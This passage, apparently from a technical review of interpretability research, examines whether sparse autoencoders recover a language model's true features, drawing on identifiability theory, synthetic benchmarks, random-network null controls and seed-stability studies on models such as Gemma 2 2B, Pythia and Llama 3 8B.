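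These two failures have different causes. Opposite features cancel before they reach the SAE. Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced exactly the same activations, so no decoder could determine the true strengths from the activations alone. In the triangle, strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would reproduce the activations exactly, but this simple encoder fails to find even that solution.

Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit where each feature is almost always absent, so that an input has at most one active feature and no others interfere with it. If the SAE also has exactly as many latents as there are features, the solution is unique. Real activations are unlikely to come close to this limit. Leask and colleagues' SAEs had an L0 of at least 35, and even if that is several times the number of active features, the true number is still far from one. Language also violates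 the assumption that features are independent, because the features of Arabic text, for example, occur together.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) covers more designs, including ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. It assumes that activations are exact linear sums of sparse, non-negative features, and it replaces the reconstruction loss with an approximation that treats each feature separately. It shows that when there are more latents than features, this approximate loss can be zero even if no latent matches a feature.

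A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct two perpendicular features exactly even if none of its latents points along either one. Suppose it has three latents, at −45, 45 and 135 degrees to the first feature, each with a ReLU encoder that measures the activation along the latent's own direction. Feature 1 alone activates the first two latents at 0.71 each, and their contributions add up to the right vector. Feature 2 alone activates the last two in the same way, and the autoencoder also reconstructs every mixture of the two features exactly.

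This remains a solution only because the reconstruction loss ignores sparsity. It uses two latents to represent one feature, so it has a higher L0 or L1 penalty than the true dictionary when features usually occur alone. Tang and colleagues' result shows that good reconstruction is not enough to identify the true features, but it doesn't establish what happens when the loss includes a sparsity penalty. The invented pair latent is a more serious problem because the penalty itself favours the wrong dictionary in that case.

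Training may also stop before it reaches the lowest loss. Tang and colleagues show that their approximate loss is piecewise biconvex, which means that as long as the same features activate the same latents, the loss is bowl-shaped in the weights of either the encoder or the decoder when the other is fixed. It need not be bowl-shaped in both sets of weights together, so training can get stuck at a point where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss.

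The simplest case that Tang and colleagues study has two perpendicular features and two latents, only one of which may fire at a time. If one latent fires for both features and reconstructs their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), while the other is dead, small changes to the encoder or the decoder don't lower the loss, even though a perfect solution exists. They prove that such a trap exists for every division of features among latents that an encoder can produce, as long as at least one latent gets two or more features. They link the same structure to feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a more general latent should cover.

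It is uncertain how much of this applies to real SAEs. With n features, each active with probability at most q, the gap between the real loss and the approximate one is at most n²q²C, where C is the largest squared reconstruction error. Tang and colleagues state this bound for q up to 1/n, but at 1/n it equals C and rules nothing out. The bound is informative only when few inputs have any active features. Their benchmark has 1,000 features, each active 1% of the time, so about ten are active per input and it lies outside this range. TopK SAEs recovered 85% of the features there, so the traps don't make recovery hopeless. Resampling dead latents lowered the final loss of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, as one would expect from the theory. Shi and colleagues point out that results like those of Cui and Tang show failures in specified models and do not prove that every trained dictionary has them.

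Sometimes the data are good enough and the error comes from the SAE. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated 768-dimensional data from 3,072 known directions, with about 60 active at a time. A ReLU SAE learned directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones, but its estimates of how much of each direction an input contained had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true amounts. Keeping the learned dictionary but computing the best amounts separately for each input raised the correlation to 0.98.

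They then used this slower calculation throughout training and added a penalty on similar latents that fire together. The resulting method recovered directions and amounts almost perfectly in all 16 of their synthetic settings, including some in which standard SAEs failed, so the data in those settings contained enough information to find the dictionary. According to Choi and colleagues, however, the known guarantees for algorithms that alternate between amounts and directions require an initial dictionary close to the true one, so they don't cover an arbitrary start.

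### Agreement between training runs

Researchers without access to the true features can still check whether separate training runs agree. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines identifiability in this weaker sense, as the requirement that two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same activations on each input, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

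Two training runs could learn identical dictionaries and still differ in which latents are active for the same input. Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary in which two different pairs of latents span the same plane. An encoder can use either pair to represent a point in that plane, with the same reconstruction and the same number of active latents.

Their positive theorem turns the classical requirements into approximate ones that refer to the data an SAE actually sees:

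- The reconstruction error is small on almost every input.
- The latents active on any two inputs, taken together, are close to perpendicular. More precisely, ‖Dz‖² stays within a factor of 1 ± δ of ‖z‖² for every combination z of those latents, where D is the dictionary. This replaces the spark condition.
- The active latents vary enough between inputs. For every latent, there must be pairs of inputs that have only that latent in common, so a latent that fires on every input would break the condition.
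- For each set of latents that fire together, the amounts spread over a region with positive volume.

If two SAEs meet these conditions, their dictionaries and amounts match, with an error that goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. The last condition excludes the invented pair latent with fixed strengths, because that latent's only nonzero value is √2 and a single point has no volume. Nelson and colleagues originally used a weaker condition, but found it insufficient when they put the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and then repaired the theorem.

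They consider violations of the volume condition pathological if activations lie on a smooth surface with enough dimensions. That assumption is an idealisation for text. A language model's token embeddings are an obvious exception, since each token has one fixed vector. Deeper layers mix in the context and produce far more varied activations.

The requirement of small error is harder to meet. On synthetic data with randomly chosen directions, Nelson and colleagues' most expressive SAE had a squared error of 0.001, and dictionaries from separate runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.999. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, scaled to length 1, the error was 0.148 and the similarity 0.80. A standard TopK SAE had a larger error, 0.166, but a slightly higher similarity, 0.81. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle, but say their SAEs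 may also be too small.

Runs can also agree on a wrong latent. In the example with fixed strengths, every run that reached the lower loss would include the invented latent. Nelson and colleagues present agreement as a prerequisite for finding true features, and they explicitly do not claim that their condition on the dictionary leads to the correct features.

### Why activations might be linear and sparse at all

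All the theorems so far assume that activations are sums of feature directions. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when training would produce such sums. In their model, underlying variables determine each input through an unknown invertible function, and the probability of each label depends on linear combinations of those variables. A network learns to predict the labels.

Zhou and Klindt distinguish two kinds of identifiability. In the weaker kind, the part of the network's representation that affects its predictions is a linear function of the underlying variables, but each neuron may mix several of them. They prove that this holds at the lowest possible loss if the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are independent combinations that matter for the labels. If the layer has fewer, the best representation is generally nonlinear, and the linear sums that SAEs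 rely on are no longer optimal.

The stronger kind recovers each variable separately. It follows if, in addition, at most k variables are nonzero at a time and the matrix of combinations has a spark greater than 2k. A sparse decoder given the matrix can then recover every variable, even when the layer has fewer dimensions than there are variables, as in superposition. An SAE also has to learn the matrix, so the classical requirements on the variety of the data apply again.

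In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, a decoder trained with access to the true variables recovered them almost perfectly at every sparsity level tested. Dictionary learning without that access reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when only one was active at a time, and did worse as more became active.

It is unclear whether a language model could satisfy these assumptions. The proof concerns the representation that a network uses directly to compute its predictions, at the global minimum of the loss. SAEs are often trained on middle layers, and real training may not reach that minimum. We also don't know how many combinations matter for predicting the next token. Since a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, there could be more such combinations than dimensions in the layer, in which case the theory would predict a nonlinear representation. Zhou and Klindt see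 the largest gap in a more basic assumption, that a true sparse process generates the data. They suggest that this may be a philosophical question that neither data nor theory can settle.

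## Experiments where the right answer is known in advance

Researchers may be unable to test whether a language model's activations come from a true sparse process, but they can build such a process themselves. They choose the feature directions and how often each feature occurs, train an SAE on the resulting vectors, and compare the directions it learns with the ones they chose. ARENA's exercise with five features is a very small example. Researchers also run null controls, in which they remove learning from either the SAE or the network and check whether the usual quality scores fall.

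### A dictionary of 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built activation vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features with random directions:

x = Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is a feature's direction, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if absent, and cᵢ is its strength, which varies around 1. The features occur independently, and an average input contains 20 of them. This study has 32 features per dimension, while earlier toy studies typically had about two. That is closer to the ratio of latents to dimensions in SAEs for language models.

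They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first few latents have to reconstruct the input by themselves, then a larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, both matching the true values. They measured each true feature's cosine with the nearest latent's direction. The Conjecture study's mean max cosine similarity is the average of this cosine over all features. The nearest of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with a given feature, so a cosine above 0.8 is very unlikely to be luck.

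When every feature was equally common, present on one input in 160, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features. Only 3 of them had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none. Yet these last three designs explained about 67% of the variance, a figure that a researcher who didn't know the true features might well accept.

TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the dictionary, so a lack of information doesn't explain why the other three designs failed. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions. If so, the limit helps even though it usually differs from the number of features present, which is exactly 20 on only about 9% of inputs.

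They then made the frequencies unequal, as they seem to be in language models. The most common features appeared in about one in 16 inputs and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Matryoshka found a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

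### Why rare features go missing

The training loss is an average over inputs, so a feature's effect on it depends on how often the feature occurs. Leaving out a feature of strength 1 that is present with probability p adds at most about p to the mean squared error. This limit is about 0.06 for the most common features in this experiment and 0.000003 for the rarest. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences. The rarer half account for about 0.7%, so an SAE could miss them all and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance.

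Two of the most common features occur together by chance on about 0.4% of inputs, and 72% of the features are rarer than that. A latent for such a pair may therefore lower the loss more than a latent for a rare feature, even though the pair is not a real feature.

Three designs also failed when all features were equally common, which frequency can't explain. Crowding is probably part of the reason, since 20 active features share only 100 dimensions. Suppose every active feature has strength 1 and an encoder measures the activation along the true direction of an absent feature. Overlap with the 20 active features scatters this reading around zero, with a standard deviation of about √(20/100), or 0.45. On a typical input, about 40 absent features would therefore give readings above 1. In Choi and colleagues' less crowded synthetic data, where a ReLU SAE learned the directions well, the same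 calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.28 and fewer than one such false reading per input.

We therefore can't assume that recovery rates like 7 to 9% apply to a language model. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features are correlated. Correlation plausibly does make recovery harder, but real layers also have far more dimensions, which makes it easier.

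Peng and colleagues interpret the bias towards common features more hopefully. In their theory, a dictionary that is too small recovers the most common features first, and larger ones add rarer features. The theory covers dictionaries whose loss is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for their size. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs had room for the true dictionary, which could have reconstructed the data exactly, so an SAE that leaves 29% of the variance unexplained is outside the theory's scope and doesn't count against it. Its failure is evidence about how SAEs encode and train.

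### Correlated and hierarchical features

Real features depend on each other. Every golden retriever is a dog, and legal terms occur together. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a larger synthetic dataset with such dependencies. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and an average input contains about 34 of them. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be present only if its parent is, and siblings never occur together. Weaker random correlations link features outside this hierarchy.

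The recommended SAE for this dataset has 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that a language model always has more features than an SAE has latents. Even a perfect SAE of this width would leave out three quarters of the features, so a high score here says nothing about completeness. Two measures compare the SAE with the truth:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one, in the way that gives the highest total similarity, and averages the absolute cosine over the pairs. Two features can't share a latent, as they can when each feature simply takes its nearest one.
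- The F1 score treats each latent as a detector of the feature it matches best. It equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and R is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best average F1, about 0.88. Raising L0 made latents detect more occurrences of their features but also fire more often when the features were absent.

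For comparison, logistic-regression probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples, reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Each probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a cut-off, which is also what determines whether a JumpReLU latent fires. A latent could therefore detect these features better than it does, but training without labels doesn't find the right weights.

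Some SAEs reconstructed the data well but recovered the true features poorly, and others did the reverse. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data best, but their recovery was poor. They choose latents one at a time, each time taking the latent that best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance while the other designs explained less, yet Matching Pursuit's MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that its more flexible encoder uses chance overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction.

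This doesn't mean that reconstruction and recovery are always at odds. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on SynthSAEBench at an L0 of 20, the two measures gave the same ranking:

| Design | Explained variance | Mean max cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

So explained variance can help rank some SAEs, but we can't use it to determine how many features an SAE has found. The ranking of designs also varies between tests. Matryoshka is last in this table but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, which used different training settings and measures of recovery and did not include TopK.

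The experiment shows that SAEs fall short even when activations really are sparse sums of feature directions, so the failures of SAEs on language models don't refute the linear representation hypothesis. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and infer that the bottleneck lies in SAEs and their training, not in the hypothesis. But the experiment can't show that the hypothesis holds for language models, because they designed the data to satisfy it. They acknowledge that they don't know how many features, how much correlation or how deep a hierarchy would be realistic, and that real networks may contain structure nobody has thought to simulate.

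### Do benchmark scores track recovery?

Researchers can't calculate MCC for a language model, so they rely on indirect scores. SAEBench is the standard collection of these. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and checked whether SAEBench's methods ranked them in the same order as MCC did. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

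Sparse probing, which selects the k latents that best indicate a concept and trains a classifier on them alone, did best. For single features common enough for the SAE to learn, its rank correlation with MCC was 0.70 with one latent, 0.76 with four and 0.49 with 16. The correlation should be low for features too rare for the SAE to have learned, and it was between 0.01 and 0.23. However, with 16 latents, the classifiers for almost every SAE were more than 99% accurate, while the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can therefore get a nearly perfect probing score even when its directions are quite inaccurate.

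Two other tests did much worse:

- Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most important for one class, such as a profession, and checks that classifiers for other classes still work. At its usual setting of ten latents, its rank correlation with MCC was −0.03.
- Spurious correlation removal takes out latents associated with a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and measures how much less the classifier relies on that cue. The rank correlation was 0.65 with ten latents removed but −0.64 with 500.

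Chanin also built an ideal SAE by hand, with 4,096 true directions and the exact strengths. Spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even at the usual setting. For SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, scores on both tests fell as training went on when 500 latents were removed. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

Experiments with synthetic features can't check scores for interpretability or for editing a model's answers, because the features have no meaning to put into words and there is no language model to edit. To check those scores, researchers need a real network and an SAE that should score badly.

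### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues made such SAEs by stopping one part from learning. If a high score requires learned features, it should fall sharply. They used three controls:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when each latent should fire.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can change, but each has to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
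- With a frozen encoder, the encoder's weights stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The study compared the controls with fully trained SAEs on four scores. The first is explained variance. For the interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini describes a latent based on texts that activate it strongly, and another instance uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the latent. Half of them do, so guessing gives 0.5. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for a concept. The editing test transfers latent values from one subject to another, for example from Tokyo to Paris. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris, such as that people there speak French. The editing score averages success at making the intended change and success at preserving the other answers.

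The main results come from BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The controls scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these figures don't all belong to the same control. The probing result comes from the frozen decoder and the editing result from the soft-frozen one, and neither does as well on the other test:

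| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen encoder also does much worse on interpretability, where only about 30% of its latents score above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on a later layer of Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3 8B, with BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs and two kinds of random starting direction. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, in 21 for probing and in 20 for editing. The gaps are often small, but the abstract's word "match" is too strong for the results as a whole.

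On Llama 3 8B, the best BatchTopK control scored 0.75 on probing, compared with 0.77 for the trained SAE, and 0.52 on editing, compared with 0.53. The editing result provides almost no evidence for either side, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 by leaving all the other facts unchanged. One JumpReLU control on this model explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485.

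The soft-frozen decoder is the most striking control because it comes closest to a trained SAE overall. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any of its 73,728 latents can reach a given feature's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out an exact match but still allows a substantial partial one. Each latent must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to where it started. The latent that starts nearest to a given feature could reach about 0.67. Two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent can end up far closer to a feature than a random direction would be.

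Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The table lists the results between those for the fully frozen and the fully trained SAE. In all five rows, the starting directions were drawn uniformly at random. The frozen decoder in the previous table started from directions that follow the spread of the real activations, so its scores differ a little from those here.

| Largest turn allowed | Minimum cosine with the start | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
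|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 18° | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 26° | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 37° | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | None | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Turning the directions by at most 18 degrees recovers most of the lost explained variance and editing score. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that SAEs mainly learn to combine nearly random directions efficiently. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most directions had barely moved. These results would also be consistent with latents that had moved part of the way towards real features, so they can't be used to decide between the two explanations.

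Probing scores hardly change from row to row, and an experiment by Chanin shows why. He shuffled the decoder of an SAE from Gemma Scope, so that each latent fired exactly as before but added a different latent's direction to the reconstruction. The probing score, measured here with five latents, went from 0.858 to 0.857, and interpretability stayed at 0.79, because both scores depend only on when a latent fires. A frozen decoder is a weak control for these scores, since the encoder can still learn. Editing uses the directions, and shuffling them lowered the editing score from 0.70 to 0.29.

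Chanin also replaced all the SAE's weights with random ones, keeping L0 the same. Probing accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.74 and the interpretability score from 0.79 to 0.69. So trained SAEs learn something that these scores reflect, but an SAE that has learned nothing can still score fairly well. A probing accuracy of 0.74 therefore means little without a random SAE's result on the same test.

Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. But they also suggest that TopK's good recovery on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple setup, since frozen versions of TopK also do well on Gemma 2 2B. If these scores don't reveal whether an SAE has recovered the true features, we can't use them to show that TopK failed to recover them on Gemma.

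### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The other null control keeps the SAE intact and randomises the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of those models. Northeastern's *Actionable Interpretability* course assigns this paper under its earlier title.

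Some copies of the network had the weights from before training began. Others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and some of these kept the trained word embeddings. For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote a description, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the latent. On the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random ones overlapped. On the smallest, the random networks scored lower, which fits Bricken and colleagues' more favourable result with a one-layer transformer.

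Heap and colleagues also fed a trained network a new random vector for every token, so that the same word never had the same embedding twice. The interpretability score then fell almost to chance. The score therefore does respond to structure, but a consistent link between words and activations is enough to make it high, and a random network preserves that link.

A short calculation shows how. Suppose the word embeddings are already sparse sums of features, x = Dz. A layer that multiplies them by a random matrix W gives

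Wx = (WD)z

The directions are new, but the amounts z are unchanged. An SAE trained on the output could find both. Its latents would then correspond to real properties of the input that the activations encode, even though the network had learned nothing. This matters for the first part of the claim about true features, because a latent can be real in this weak sense without reflecting anything the network learned in training.

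Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which may add to the effect. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through small random networks with a ReLU and found that an SAE could represent the output more sparsely than the input. They leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve sparse structure or create it.

Trained and random networks did differ in their latents. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread across tokens. In trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks, it stayed low, and many latents fired on only one or a few tokens. This supports the suspicion that single-word latents inflate the scores of random networks. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* made the same point after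 noticing that the sample latents for random networks in the paper's appendix each fired on a single token.

Heap and colleagues compare SAEs on trained and random transformers using average scores, which don't separate single-word latents from abstract ones. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in the trained transformers. In an earlier study, SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random networks. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts are often already sparse in the text, as rare words are, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork may not be sparse in the record of the moves.

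## Dictionaries of different sizes, seeds and settings trained on one network

Heap and colleagues kept the SAE's design fixed and randomised the network. Researchers can also keep the network fixed and train several SAEs on it that differ in one setting, such as the width or the random starting weights. The network's features are then the same, so any difference between the dictionaries comes from the SAEs. If every SAE found the network's complete list of indivisible features, the dictionaries would match.

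### Feature splitting

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues introduced the term feature splitting for cases where a wider dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. For example, their latent for base64 text split into three. One fires mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

The network treats letters and digits in base64 differently. Its tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token is never followed by another digit, and the digit latent makes digits less likely as the next token. Splitting can therefore reveal distinctions that a smaller dictionary combines.

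As the dictionary got wider, some latents for mathematics and physics split and others merged, so the splits did not form a tree in which every narrow latent descends from a single broad one. Splitting alone would fit the conjecture that a small dictionary summarises the true features. Merging is harder to reconcile with it, because a latent that merges two others may be a compound rather than a single true feature.

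### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues developed a method, SAE stitching, to find out whether a wider dictionary adds information or only restates what a narrower one already has. It moves latents from the wider SAE into the narrower one and measures the reconstruction error:

1. For each latent in the wider SAE, find the most similar decoder direction in the narrower SAE.
2. If their cosine similarity is below 0.7, call the latent novel and add it to the narrower SAE.
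3. Otherwise, call it a reconstruction latent and link it to every latent in the narrower SAE with a similarity above 0.7.
4. Swap each linked group as a whole, removing the old latents and inserting the new ones. Adding the new ones without removing the old would count the same content twice.

The researchers chose a threshold of 0.7 because, on GPT-2 Small, adding latents below this similarity tended to lower the error, while adding latents above it tended to raise the error. The threshold was 0.4 on Gemma 2 2B, so it is a rule of thumb that they fitted to each network.

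Widening an SAE on GPT-2 Small from 768 latents to 1,536 produced 657 novel latents, which together lowered the squared error by almost 10%. One of these fires on "make sure", and the closest latents in the narrower dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The narrower SAE's error rises from 2.70 on other inputs to 3.29 on inputs where this latent fires, while the wider SAE's error rises much less, from 2.23 to 2.52.

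Stitching tests the third part of the claim about true features, that the dictionary is complete. The researchers found novel latents each time they doubled the dictionary's size, up to 12,288 latents, so each narrower dictionary lacked something that the activations contain. The method can show that a dictionary is incomplete but not that it is complete, because a wider one might still add more. Someone who believes in true features can easily accept this result, since a dictionary with too few latents must leave some features out.

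The reconstruction latents are harder to reconcile with the claim. Some of them resemble several latents in the narrower dictionary, as a latent for blue squares would resemble both a "blue" latent and a "square" latent. Swapping them in almost always lowers L0, so they may be compounds that the sparsity penalty favours.

### Latents made of other latents

The second part of the claim is that latents are indivisible. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an existing SAE. The meta-SAE approximates each direction as a sum of a few meta-latents. Theirs had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary.

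The meta-SAE represents the latent for Albert Einstein as a sum of meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. It breaks a latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check these decompositions on a larger scale, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick out the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

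The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest direction from that SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction got only slightly worse. So a wide dictionary's directions are partly sums of a narrow dictionary's directions.

This doesn't prove that the Einstein latent is a compound. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. The overlap between the latent's direction and the one for scientists could also mean either that the SAE merged several separate features into one latent, or that the network has a single Einstein feature whose direction lies close to those of related features. Bricken and colleagues expected the network to place related features close together, because features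 with similar effects on the output need similar activations.

A meta-SAE would split the direction in either case. A better test would be to remove only the part of the latent that the meta-latents don't explain, and check whether the network can still complete facts about Einstein. If it can, the Einstein latent is probably just a combination of the meta-latents.

### Training runs with different random seeds

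The fourth part of the claim is that another training run would give the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which determines an SAE's starting weights.

The researchers paired the latents of two SAEs one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both.

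By this rule, two TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. SAEs with 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of one run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Latents without a counterpart can still be interpretable. One of them fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use this description to predict quite accurately when it fires. Its similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a single run evidently misses some interpretable latents that another run finds. This is evidence that one run's dictionary is incomplete, as well as that runs disagree.

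How much SAEs trained from different seeds agree depends on their design and training. ReLU and Gated SAEs agreed more between seeds than TopK SAEs did. In a Gated SAE, separate parts of the encoder determine whether a latent fires and how strongly. Leask and colleagues compared ReLU SAEs of equal width on GPT-2 Small and found that 94% of latents had a match, although they looked only at decoder directions. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments on Pythia, agreement fell as they added latents or let more of them fire at once, and it rose with longer training.

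In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated, for each latent, the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average share was about 75%. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table gives their results for several designs, all with 16,384 latents.

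| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

ReLU SAEs agree most but are the worst at reconstruction. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents in the main TopK setting, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

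Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the network's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents fire less than half as often. Descriptions of unstable latents were also more likely to be about spelling, with 39% mentioning substrings, compared with 11% for stable latents.

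They also trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, where hardly any latents were stable across seeds. Agreement between seeds therefore distinguishes a trained network from a random one, which interpretability scores may not do. This makes it some of the better evidence that SAEs find something the network has learned.

Unstable latents lie mostly in the same region of the activation space from run to run, and that region has fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable latents occupy. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with synthetic data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrestricted directions, another 20 lay in one plane, and each input contained eight features. Their SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of about 25%.

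One would expect this from the classical uniqueness theorems, since 20 directions in a plane violate the spark condition. The SAEs can find the plane, but the activations don't determine the directions within it. If a language model packs some of its features into few dimensions, it could have a definite list of features that no SAE can recover from the activations alone. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent has this cause.

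One proposed remedy is the archetypal SAE, which Fel and colleagues introduced for vision models in 2025. Gerasimov and colleagues describe it as anchoring each dictionary direction to archetypes derived from the data, so that the dictionary depends less on the random starting weights. Their own remedy was to pool the latents of several runs, remove near-duplicates, and start a new SAE from the latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal SAE.

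Such methods make dictionaries more useful to researchers who need to refer to the same latent more than once. But they can't establish that the latents are the network's features, because a method that always returned the neuron axes would also give the same result every time.

### The amount of training data

SAEs can also differ because they were trained on different amounts of data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. For Gemma 2 2B, the table lists the share of latents that matched the reference.

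| Training vectors | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

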